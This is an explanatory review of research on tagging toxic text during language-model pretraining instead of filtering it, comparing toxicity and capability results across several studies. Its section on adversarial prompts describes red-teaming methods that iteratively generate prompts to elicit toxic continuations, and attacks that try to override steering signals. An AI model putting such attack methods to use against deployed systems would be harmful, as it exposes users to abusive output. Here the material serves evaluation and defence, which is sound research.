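# Tagging toxic text during language model pretraining instead of removing it

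## What does it mean to tag toxic text instead of removing it?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Developers collect a huge corpus of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's weights so that it assigns a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text before it. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives in the manner of its training text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. It learns these behaviors in post-training, when developers turn it into an assistant.

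Web text contains insults, slurs and threats, so a base model produces them too. Before training, developers can score every document with a classifier and delete the ones it rates as toxic. They can instead keep those documents and add tags to the training text that mark passages as toxic or non-toxic. The model can then learn what toxic text is, and a user can steer it away from producing such text by putting the non-toxic tag before the prompt.

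### Measuring toxicity

In nearly all of this research, text counts as toxic if a classifier gives it a high score. The most common classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. The service scores a short text between 0 and 1, and researchers usually call the text toxic if it scores above 0.5. Some studies instead use Detoxify, an open classifier trained on comments that people labeled for Jigsaw.

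By this measure, toxic documents make up a few per cent of a corpus. In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) put the share at 4.3% of the web pages OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-2, and at 2.1% of an open imitation of that corpus. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and found that 4.14% of the samples scored above 0.5. The share ranged from 0.1% in a database of medical research grants to 18% in a collection of books.

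Gehman and colleagues also built the test that most later studies use. RealToxicityPrompts consists of about 100,000 sentences from the open web corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. The prompts are the first halves of these sentences. A model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. Researchers usually report both figures separately for the roughly 22,000 toxic prompts and the 77,000 non-toxic ones.

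The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. This is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxic rate of only about 2.6% per continuation would give the 0.48.

The scores deserve moderate trust. Three of the researchers behind the test judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and agreed with the classifier on 80%. They also treated the score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrates it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that the calibration assumes an even split between toxic and non-toxic text, which no real corpus comes close to having.

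Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier without notice. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Figures from 2020 and 2023 are therefore on different scales, and the reliable comparisons are those within one study, scored at one time. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to redo the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues warn that when the same classifier filters the training data and evaluates the finished model, its errors go unnoticed in both steps. The warning applies equally when the classifier tags the data instead.

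### One forum post under four treatments

Suppose someone posts this reply on a local forum: "Only an idiot takes the ring road at five. Leave at three and go through the village." A classifier gives it a toxicity score of 0.6, just over the usual cutoff. A developer could do any of the following with it.

| Treatment | What enters the corpus |
|---|---|
| Left alone | The post as written |
| Deleted | Nothing, or a non-toxic document in its place |
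| Control token | One special vocabulary item that stands for "toxic", then the post |
| Written label | The words "This is a toxic post. Post:", then the post |

If the post is neither removed nor tagged, the model learns something from it about traffic and about how forum replies are written, including that they sometimes open with an insult. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the insult from the advice, so the model learns to produce each about as often as people do.

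Deleting a text that contains both an insult and advice removes the advice along with the insult. It also removes an example of an insult, and a model needs such examples to recognise insults later in other people's writing.

When a toxic post has a control token in front of it, the model can still learn everything it would have learned from the post alone, and it can also learn that the token goes with insults. The token is a new vocabulary entry with no initial meaning. The model learns what it means from the documents that follow it, with thousands of rude documents after the toxic token and many more ordinary ones after the non-toxic token.

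The written label sets up the same association in plain English. Its wording comes from Prabhumoye and colleagues, who also tried numeric labels, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for clean ones. Unlike a new token, the word "toxic" occurs throughout the corpus, including in news stories about online abuse and in forum rules, so a model might connect the label with what it learns there. It is uncertain whether a tag needs such a meaning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents, then replaced each address with a random string. The model's average over ten benchmarks stayed at 56.7, which suggests that grouping the documents was enough. Those benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not toxicity.

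### What the training maximises

Write x for a document made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to maximise the log-probability of the documents in the corpus, and the probability of one document breaks up into a chain of next-token predictions:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Filtering keeps this objective and changes the data. In the notation of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a document on the wrong side of the threshold contributes zero to the objective. Korbak and colleagues prefer to keep such documents, so that the model can learn from unwanted text without imitating it when people use the model.

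Their method, conditional training, puts a tag c in front of the text and then trains as before. The model now maximises the joint probability of tag and text:

log p(c, x) = log p(c) + log p(x | c)

The first term trains the model to predict which tag will appear. When each document has a single tag at its start, the model can learn little from this term beyond how common each tag is. (Korbak and colleagues put a tag before every sentence, so the term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be toxic.) The second term, which matters more, trains the model to predict the text given the tag, so it learns one distribution for toxic documents and another for the rest. To get clean text, a user places the non-toxic tag at the start and samples from p(x | c = non-toxic). If there is a prompt, it goes after the tag and the model continues from there.

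Some versions drop the first term. Gao and colleagues computed the loss only on the document's tokens because also training on the prefix slightly hurt performance in their early trials. This leaves p(x | c), and steering works the same way.

A tag is an extra token in the context, and every document, whichever tag it carries, adjusts the same weights in a single network. Most of what makes the forum post predictable has nothing to do with its rudeness. English grammar, the meaning of "ring road" and the fact that traffic is heavy at five are the same in polite posts, so what the model learns about them from toxic documents applies to non-toxic text too. The tag improves prediction only where toxic and non-toxic text differ, and there training makes the model's output depend on the tag.

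Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 25 is toxic, and that toxic and non-toxic documents use the words "Only an" equally often. The next word is "idiot" 30% of the time in toxic documents and 0.1% of the time in the others. Ordinary training pushes the model towards the weighted average, about 1.3%. If the documents are tagged, the model can learn both probabilities, and the non-toxic tag selects the lower one. That probability is still above zero. The training objective doesn't forbid insults after the non-toxic tag, and any toxic document that the classifier mislabels as non-toxic makes them more likely.

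Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this division of labour on artificial text, where they knew the right answers. They generated sequences from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices, and put codes for some or all of those choices in front of half the training sequences. The models predicted the next token substantially better when given codes at test time, so a single set of weights had learned the separate distributions. Without codes at test time, their average loss matched that of a model trained without codes.

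The average hid a weakness on short prompts, though. From an opening of five tokens, the model trained without codes completed 81% of sequences grammatically, while the model trained with all five codes completed none. By 25 tokens the two were level. A model trained without codes has to infer the grammar from the text alone, so it practices this on every sequence, and codes take some of that practice away. A toxicity tag is closer to a single two-way code, and the model trained with one code managed 80% at five tokens, so toxicity tagging may avoid the worst of this problem. The result is still a reason to check how tagged models behave on short prompts with no tag.

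### From control codes to toxicity tokens

Tags like these were first used in large-scale pretraining to control style and subject. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research pretrained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text, with a control code at the start of every training sequence. The codes came from the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums, so nobody had to label the text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which compared its method with CTRL, counted around 50 codes.

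CTRL continued the same prompt very differently under different codes. Given the opening "A knife", the code for horror stories led to a stabbing scene and a scream, and the code for reviews led to "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." A star rating could follow the review code. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. The rating is the closest thing in CTRL to a toxicity tag, since it marks a quality of the text rather than its origin. Web pages had their own addresses as codes, and even invented addresses worked. Given a made-up CNN link about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush, Obama or Trump depending on the year in the link. Keskar and colleagues printed samples as evidence for all of this but did not count how often the codes had the intended effect.

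The researchers also used the model to rank the likely sources of a sentence. Once a model has learned p(x | c), Bayes' rule gives the probability of each code for a given text, p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c). By the same reasoning, a model with toxicity tags can also serve as a toxicity classifier. The source rankings were fragile, though, and adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed them.

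CTRL's codes were weak protection against toxicity. Gehman and colleagues ran CTRL on their non-toxic prompts and measured a toxicity probability of 0.50 with the code for web links and 0.44 with the code for Wikipedia, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2. The Wikipedia code clearly reduced toxicity when there was no prompt, but a few words of web text in the prompt largely cancelled this effect.

They next made toxicity itself the attribute. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents from the open web corpus, each starting with a token that marked it as toxic or non-toxic, and put the non-toxic token before every prompt at test time. For comparison, they continued pretraining two other copies of GPT-2 on a similar number of documents without these tokens, one on only non-toxic text and the other on only toxic text. The toxicity probabilities were as follows.

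| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Continued with attribute tokens | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Continued on non-toxic text only | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Continued on toxic text only | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

On its face, tagging did much worse than training on clean text alone. The tokens lowered the figure for non-toxic prompts by four points, while clean text cut it by more than half. Expected maximum toxicity started at 0.51 and fell to 0.49 with the tokens and 0.37 with clean text.

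However, the two methods did not train on comparable documents. The clean corpus held the least toxic 2% of the web pages, with an average toxicity score of 0.021, while the tagged corpus was a random sample. If 2.1% of that sample was toxic, like the corpus it came from, only about 3,000 documents followed the toxic token, and the non-toxic token preceded nearly everything else. In effect, the non-toxic token marked ordinary web text, which GPT-2 already wrote. A fairer test would have used that token only for pages as clean as those in the clean corpus.

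The tokens were also introduced only after GPT-2 had finished pretraining on 40 GB of untagged text. More recent evidence suggests that timing matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops continuations the model associates with a harm tag, gave the safest results when the safety data was included from the very beginning of pretraining. The 2020 experiment is therefore weak evidence about tags that are present from the first step, as they were in the work of Korbak and colleagues.

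More recent work has returned to source codes. Gao and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining, then on plain documents for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a standard model's average benchmark score with a third less data. Prompting it with Wikipedia's address also brought the average Detoxify toxicity score of its output well below a standard model's. However, the samples had no other prompt, and CTRL's Wikipedia code had also done well under that condition.

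Tagging toxic text has to do two things to be worth more than deleting it. The first is to provide the benefit of exposure, since a model trained on toxic text should be better at recognising it, and perhaps at avoiding it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering gives durable protection against dangerous biological knowledge. It also discusses a possible reason why filtering has worked less well against toxicity, which is that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. This is unproven, but plausible for rudeness, which takes no special knowledge to produce.

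The second is clean default generation, meaning clean output when the prompt contains no tag, which matters because most users will never type one. CTRL had no such mode, because every sequence it trained on began with a code, and Gehman and colleagues tested their tagged model only with the non-toxic token in place. Gao and colleagues did test without the tag. A model trained only on tagged documents averaged 50.3 on their benchmarks, against 55.7 for a standard model, and ending training with untagged documents restored its general ability. The requirement for toxicity is stricter, because a model that returns to writing like its whole corpus will also write toxic text.

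## What is lost when toxic documents are removed?

Tagging toxic text takes more work than deleting it, so it is worth doing only if deletion has drawbacks. Deletion leaves the model with less training text overall and fewer examples of toxic language. The model may also be harder to correct in post-training because it has learned less about what it should avoid. Most experiments measure these losses together, but they can be partly separated.

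### Less text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They trained three more models on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. C4's makers had already removed pages containing words from a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents scored 0.5 or more. But the three thresholds were so strict that they removed 15%, 43% and 78% of the documents.

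| Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on clean text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of text it has not seen, so lower is better. Clean text means documents that scored below 0.1, and toxic text means documents that scored at least 0.5.

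Even the mildest filter made the model much less toxic, and it barely hurt performance on clean text. The strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, hurt the model substantially, leaving its overall loss about the same as that of a 417-million-parameter model trained on all of C4. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, but human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changed by 4% at most.

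A filter meant only to remove toxic documents would not normally delete 78% of C4. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested more usual cutoffs. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a version of C4 made without the word list, removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead, those scoring below 0.06. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and to identify toxic text. The table gives the percentage change relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

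| Text removed | Corpus kept | Question answering | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |

The fall in question answering seems to have depended more on which text was removed than on how much. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less text may explain the fall, but their other results make this doubtful. Removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus improved question answering, while removing the most toxic 5% made it slightly worse. A separate filter for low-quality pages removed 9% of the corpus and raised the score by 2.5%.

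One possible reason is that toxic documents are often good in other respects. In both corpora that Longpre and colleagues examined, documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and had higher text quality than documents with low scores. Books were the clearest case, with the most profanity and sexual content of any source and also some of the best prose. The researchers trained each model only once, though, so differences of less than a percentage point may be noise.

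In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the boldest claim for using more data rather than filtering it. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the web archive behind C4 and many other corpora, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, with many passes over the same text. From about 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. The smallest model showed no sign of reaching that point. For all of Common Crawl, they project that not filtering would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest pretraining run they cite.

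This experiment bears on toxicity only indirectly. None of the five filters targets toxic language. They select for English, common function words and pages that resemble good reference text, and against repetition. The experiment measures loss on C4, educational web pages and synthetic text, which indicates how well a model predicts respectable writing but not how often it writes something abusive. At most, it shows that a large enough model, trained for long enough, can absorb a lot of bad text without getting worse at predicting good text.

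In one side experiment, Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had randomly shuffled, in twice the quantity of the original sample. A 330-million-parameter model benefited overall, but the advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where a model has no information about which kind of document it is in. A tag at the start would provide that information.

### Less knowledge of toxic language

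Welbl and colleagues' mildest filter separates the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of training on less data fairly well. It raised the model's loss by 0.03 on clean text and by 0.54 on toxic text, so the probability the model gave a typical token fell by about 3% in clean documents and by about 42% in toxic ones. The 417-million-parameter model trained on all of C4 predicted toxic text better than this much larger model trained on filtered data, with a loss of 2.91 against 3.16, although it was worse at everything else.

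Whether a higher loss on toxic text counts as damage is debatable. A model that assigns low probability to insults rarely writes them, so the higher loss is much of what the developer wanted. It becomes a problem if the model also gets worse at understanding toxic text that people write, for example when a forum uses it to moderate posts.

There is some evidence that removing toxic documents makes a model worse at identifying toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a small toxicity classifier on the internal representations of their models. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, identification got worse with every stricter cutoff, even though each model was fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task. Removing the *least* toxic text also left less to train on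 but improved identification, so the amount of text alone cannot explain these results.

The deficit was largest on difficult material. With the strictest filter, the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth round of DynaHate, an adversarial set of hateful and harmless posts. At ordinary cutoffs the average deficit was only one or two per cent, which many developers would accept.

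Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. A result from Welbl and colleagues supports this. They had a model trained on unfiltered text write up to four continuations of each prompt, stopping when a separate classifier accepted one. This lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, without removing any training text.

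Filters also delete text that isn't toxic, and some groups lose more of it than others. When trained on unfiltered data, Welbl and colleagues' model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. When trained on filtered data, it did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already worse at predicting the African-American English tweets.

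More recent filters have similar faults, though these vary by the kind of filter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while a trained toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

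### Harder correction afterwards

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from the abusive forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the corpus. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately with 25% 4chan than with none. Before any detoxification, the models trained with more 4chan were more toxic. On ToxiGen prompts, the average toxicity score, out of 100, was 41 without 4chan and 50 with 10%. The order reversed when the researchers steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity during generation. Weak steering lowered the score to 36 without 4chan and 16 with 10%, at almost the same loss on ordinary text.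 Direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the score to 39 without 4chan and 27 with 10%. With supervised fine-tuning, the two models' scores differed by less than two points.

The gain in steerability is large, but Li and colleagues added toxic text to a clean corpus, and a 10% share is more than most corpora contain. At 5%, closer to the share in GPT-2's training data, preference optimisation gave a score of 34, about half the benefit seen at 10%. *Deep Ignorance* notes that other researchers have seen harmful training data lead to safer models, so the effect is probably not specific to 4chan.

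### The case for deleting it anyway

A defender of filtering can accept all these measurements and still argue that removing toxic documents does little harm. Toxic documents are a few per cent of most corpora. Most of the general damage in Welbl and colleagues' experiment came from thresholds so strict that nearly everything they removed was harmless. Longpre and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9 reduced toxic generation by 9% and lowered performance on both question answering and toxicity identification by less than 1%. Developers can also replace the missing text. The RefinedWeb recipe that Mohri and colleagues tested already discards 87% of Common Crawl for reasons unrelated to toxicity, and a developer who can discard that much will not run short of text by removing a few per cent more.

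The share of toxic text is sometimes large, however. At a cutoff of 0.5, filtering removed 24% of the text in Longpre and colleagues' version of C4, whereas Welbl and colleagues had counted 0.6% of documents as toxic at the same cutoff. The word list probably explains much of the gap, since applying it alone to the Longpre version removed 21%.

A better argument for removal is that it doesn't have to take out whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. They either replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder or left them in place and skipped them when computing the loss. Applied to the forum reply about the ring road, such a filter could take out "Only an idiot" and keep the advice. If it only left those tokens out of the loss, the model would still read the insult and learn what people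 tend to write after one, but it wouldn't be trained to produce it. This would provide much of the benefit expected from tagging without requiring the user to put anything in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford tested filtering on medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did. In the largest models, replacing tokens left the model as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering documents left it as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

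The models were also trained to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with replaced tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused health questions and ordinary requests at nearly the same rate. So removal can make later correction easier if it targets individual tokens rather than whole documents.

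This probably does not carry over to toxicity, for a reason Rathi and Radford give. A model without medical training can refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar, but toxic text is mostly made of familiar words and is toxic because of how people use them. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that had seen no toxic language might likewise recognize a slur as unusual but fail to distinguish a threat from a joke.

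### What a tag could recover

Tagging avoids any loss of volume because it keeps every document in the corpus, including harmless ones that a classifier wrongly flags. The model can still learn from a wrongly flagged page about gay people or tweet in African-American English, but it learns to associate them with the toxic tag, so it may write less text like them when a user asks for non-toxic text. But lost volume is the easiest loss to make up by other means, so avoiding it is a weak reason for tagging unless text is scarce.

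Preserving the model's knowledge of toxic language is a better reason to tag toxic documents instead of removing them. A model trained with tags learns separate probabilities for toxic and non-toxic text, so it could in principle predict toxic text as well as Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model while generating as little of it as their filtered ones. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that tagging would make the model modestly better at recognizing toxic text on average, with a larger gain on hard cases.

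It is much less certain that tagging would also preserve the ease of correction that Li and colleagues found. The 4chan posts in those experiments had no tags, so the models had to infer the kind of text from the words alone, which may be why they represented toxicity so clearly. A tag identifies toxic text before the first word. This could sharpen the model's distinction between toxic and other text, or it could deprive the model of practice in making that distinction, as the codes did for short prompts in Higuchi and colleagues' artificial grammars. In the second case, post-training on untagged conversations would have less to build on.

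## What happened when every sentence was marked good or bad?

Filtering experiments can show what a model loses when toxic documents are removed, but not whether tagging those documents instead would prevent the loss. Korbak and colleagues at the University of Sussex, New York University, Anthropic and other institutions tested this in 2023. They used toxicity tags from the first step of pretraining, whereas Gehman and colleagues had added theirs to GPT-2 after its pretraining. Korbak's team also tried four other ways of using the same toxicity scores, including filtering.

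### Marking the sentences

The training text was 1.95 million documents (3.32 billion tokens) sampled from the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences and used Detoxify to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. They scored sentences rather than whole documents because Detoxify had been trained on short comments. They put a "good" token before each sentence that scored low enough and a "bad" token before the rest. CTRL had used one code per training sequence, but tagging each sentence worked substantially better.

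In the forum reply, "Only an idiot takes the ring road at five" would get the bad token, and the advice after it would get its own tag. A single tag for the whole post would label the insult and the advice the same way.

The threshold was a toxicity probability of 0.00056, almost 900 times lower than the usual cutoff of 0.5. The researchers later said that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token. The rest got the bad one, including many that no reader would find rude. The advice to leave at three would get the good token only if Detoxify scored it among the least toxic sentences in the corpus. Korbak and colleagues trained models with several thresholds and chose between them based on how toxic the models' output was and how closely it matched GPT-3's.

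A strict threshold keeps nearly all toxic text away from the good token, so the model is unlikely to produce an insult after it. Gehman and colleagues' non-toxic token preceded ordinary web text, which may be why it had so little effect. But a strict threshold also makes the bad token uninformative, because most other sentences get it too. If 2% of sentences are toxic by the usual cutoff and all of them get the bad token, they make up only 2.1% of the sentences with that token. The model can learn from the tags what very clean text is like, but it has to learn what toxic text is like from the words themselves, as a model trained without tags does.

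The researchers left a random 1% of sentences untagged. This slightly improved one of their capability measures, which compares a model with GPT-3, and hardly affected toxicity. GPT-3's text contains no tags, which puts a model that has only seen tagged sentences at a disadvantage.

To generate text, the researchers started each sample with the good token and banned both tokens from the output by setting their probabilities to zero. Otherwise, the model would put a tag before each new sentence, as in its training text, and the tag could be the bad one. The ban means that only the first sentence has a tag directly before it. If the later sentences are also clean, this is because clean sentences usually follow other clean sentences.

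### Other uses of the same scores

All the models had 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and were trained on the same number of tokens. One was trained normally. The others used the scores as follows.

*Filtering* removed every document whose average sentence score was above 0.00078. About a quarter of the documents remained, so the model trained on them four times to reach the same number of tokens.

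*Unlikelihood training* trains normally on sentences below the threshold. For each token in the other sentences, it maximises log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. This trains the model to give a lower probability to every word in those sentences, including the harmless ones.

*Reward-weighted regression* trains on every sentence but multiplies its log-probability by exp(−s/β), where s is the toxicity score and β is a constant. With β set to 1, as in this experiment, the weight ranges from 1 for a perfectly clean sentence to 0.37 for a certainly toxic one.

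*Advantage-weighted regression* also trains the model to predict each sentence's score while processing it, and gives more weight to sentences that are less toxic than predicted.

### Toxicity and capability

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples of up to 128 tokens from each model, without a prompt, and scored them with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0141 for the model trained normally and 0.0011 for the tagged model, about a thirteenth as high. Filtering gave the second-lowest score. The scores of the tagged and filtered models fell throughout training, with no clear sign of levelling off. The two reward-weighted methods reduced toxicity only slightly, which is unsurprising if a toxic sentence keeps more than a third of its weight.

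Averages this low depend on a small number of bad samples, so the researchers also measured the highest score expected among 25 samples. Tagging greatly reduced that score too.

A model can avoid toxic text by writing badly, so the researchers measured capability separately. One measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence from GPT-3. They took 4,096 passages written by GPT-3 and compared the log-probabilities that GPT-3 and their own model gave each one. A smaller average difference means the model's distribution is closer to that of GPT-3, a much more capable model. The tagged model, with the good token before each passage, came closer to GPT-3 than any of the four alternatives. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, it was slightly more accurate than the model trained in the ordinary way. The alternatives were all less accurate, and unlikelihood training did very badly.

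The researchers also fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that cover grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and inference.

| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 |
| Good and bad tokens | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |
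| No pretraining | 53.4 |

Neither tagging nor filtering hurt performance much on this test, and the 0.4-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs. The reward-weighted methods may have scored low because they had fewer weight updates. The batch size chosen for them in the search for good settings was 16 times as large as the other methods', so they had only a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text.

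Korbak and colleagues take the GLUE results as evidence that a tagged model learns from the whole corpus without learning to repeat its worst parts, and the results do support this for general language skills. They don't show that the model got better at recognising abuse, because none of the eight tasks involves identifying toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering harms this ability, which is the benefit of exposure that matters most for toxicity.

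Tagging made the vocabulary of the samples less varied than the ordinary model's, and filtering had a similar but weaker effect. Neither made the text noticeably repetitive. Some loss of variety is natural when the good token marks only the most innocuous 5% of sentences.

Detoxify both assigned the tags and scored the output, an arrangement that Hartmann and colleagues warn about, so the low scores show only that the model learned to avoid what Detoxify flags. Gao and colleagues also found low toxicity with Wikipedia's address, using the same sampling test but tags chosen without Detoxify. Their finding makes it less likely that the original result came only from using the same classifier for both tasks, although a Wikipedia address changes the text's subject and style as well as its toxicity.

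Filtering did better than tagging in one of the researchers' parallel experiments, which trained models on Python code and tagged each line by whether it broke the language's official style guide. The filtered model broke the rules less often than the tagged one. It was also the only alternative that matched ordinary training at solving programming problems when given 100 attempts. Whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it, so tagging individual lines may not suit this kind of fault.

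### Adversarial prompts

CTRL's Wikipedia code had also worked well without a prompt but failed when web text followed it. Korbak and colleagues therefore tested their models against prompts designed to produce toxic continuations. They started with a pool of prompts from the most challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts and measured the average toxicity of 512 continuations of each. They then drew four prompts, favouring those with the most toxic continuations, showed them to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and asked it for more incomplete sentences likely to get an offensive ending. They added the new prompts to the pool and repeated the procedure for ten rounds. For the tagged model, they put the good token before the prompt and banned the bad token from the continuation.

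Even after the last round, the tagged model was far less toxic than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten. But every model became more toxic as the search went on, and none leveled off. The most effective prompts against the ordinary model were strings of obscenities, and its continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.96. The worst prompt for the tagged model was "You're so stupid, you", with an average of 0.16, which is a sixth of the ordinary model's worst score but about 150 times the tagged model's average without a prompt.

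A prompt like this puts the tag and the words in conflict. In training, the good token almost never preceded an insult, so the model had no examples of how to continue such a sentence politely. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the general problem in terms of probabilities. If f is the kind of text, a model without tags predicts the next token x from the context c as

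p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) p(f | c)

where the sum runs over all kinds of text. The second factor is the model's guess at the kind of text, and anyone who writes part of the context can change it. A tag is supposed to settle the matter. However, a tag in the form of a token is part of the same context, so other text can compete with it.

Castillo and colleagues therefore gave the tags a separate input that the text cannot alter. They replaced the two labels with 844 features of meaning and style, derived from the internal activations of another language model. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model to use these features when predicting each stretch of text. An attacker then searched for additions to the prompt that would remove a chosen concept from the output. The model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant prompted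 to express the same concept.

Some of that difference comes simply from training a model to follow such signals. Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary pretrained model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow steering instructions, kept 85% under the same attack. Under stronger attacks that optimised the input directly, it kept between 33% and 42% and lost its advantage over Qwen, while the model with the separate input kept 81% or more. Toxicity was not a focus of these tests, so they show only that signals from pretraining can hold up well against a hostile prompt. It is still unknown whether a separate input would do the same for the good and bad tokens.

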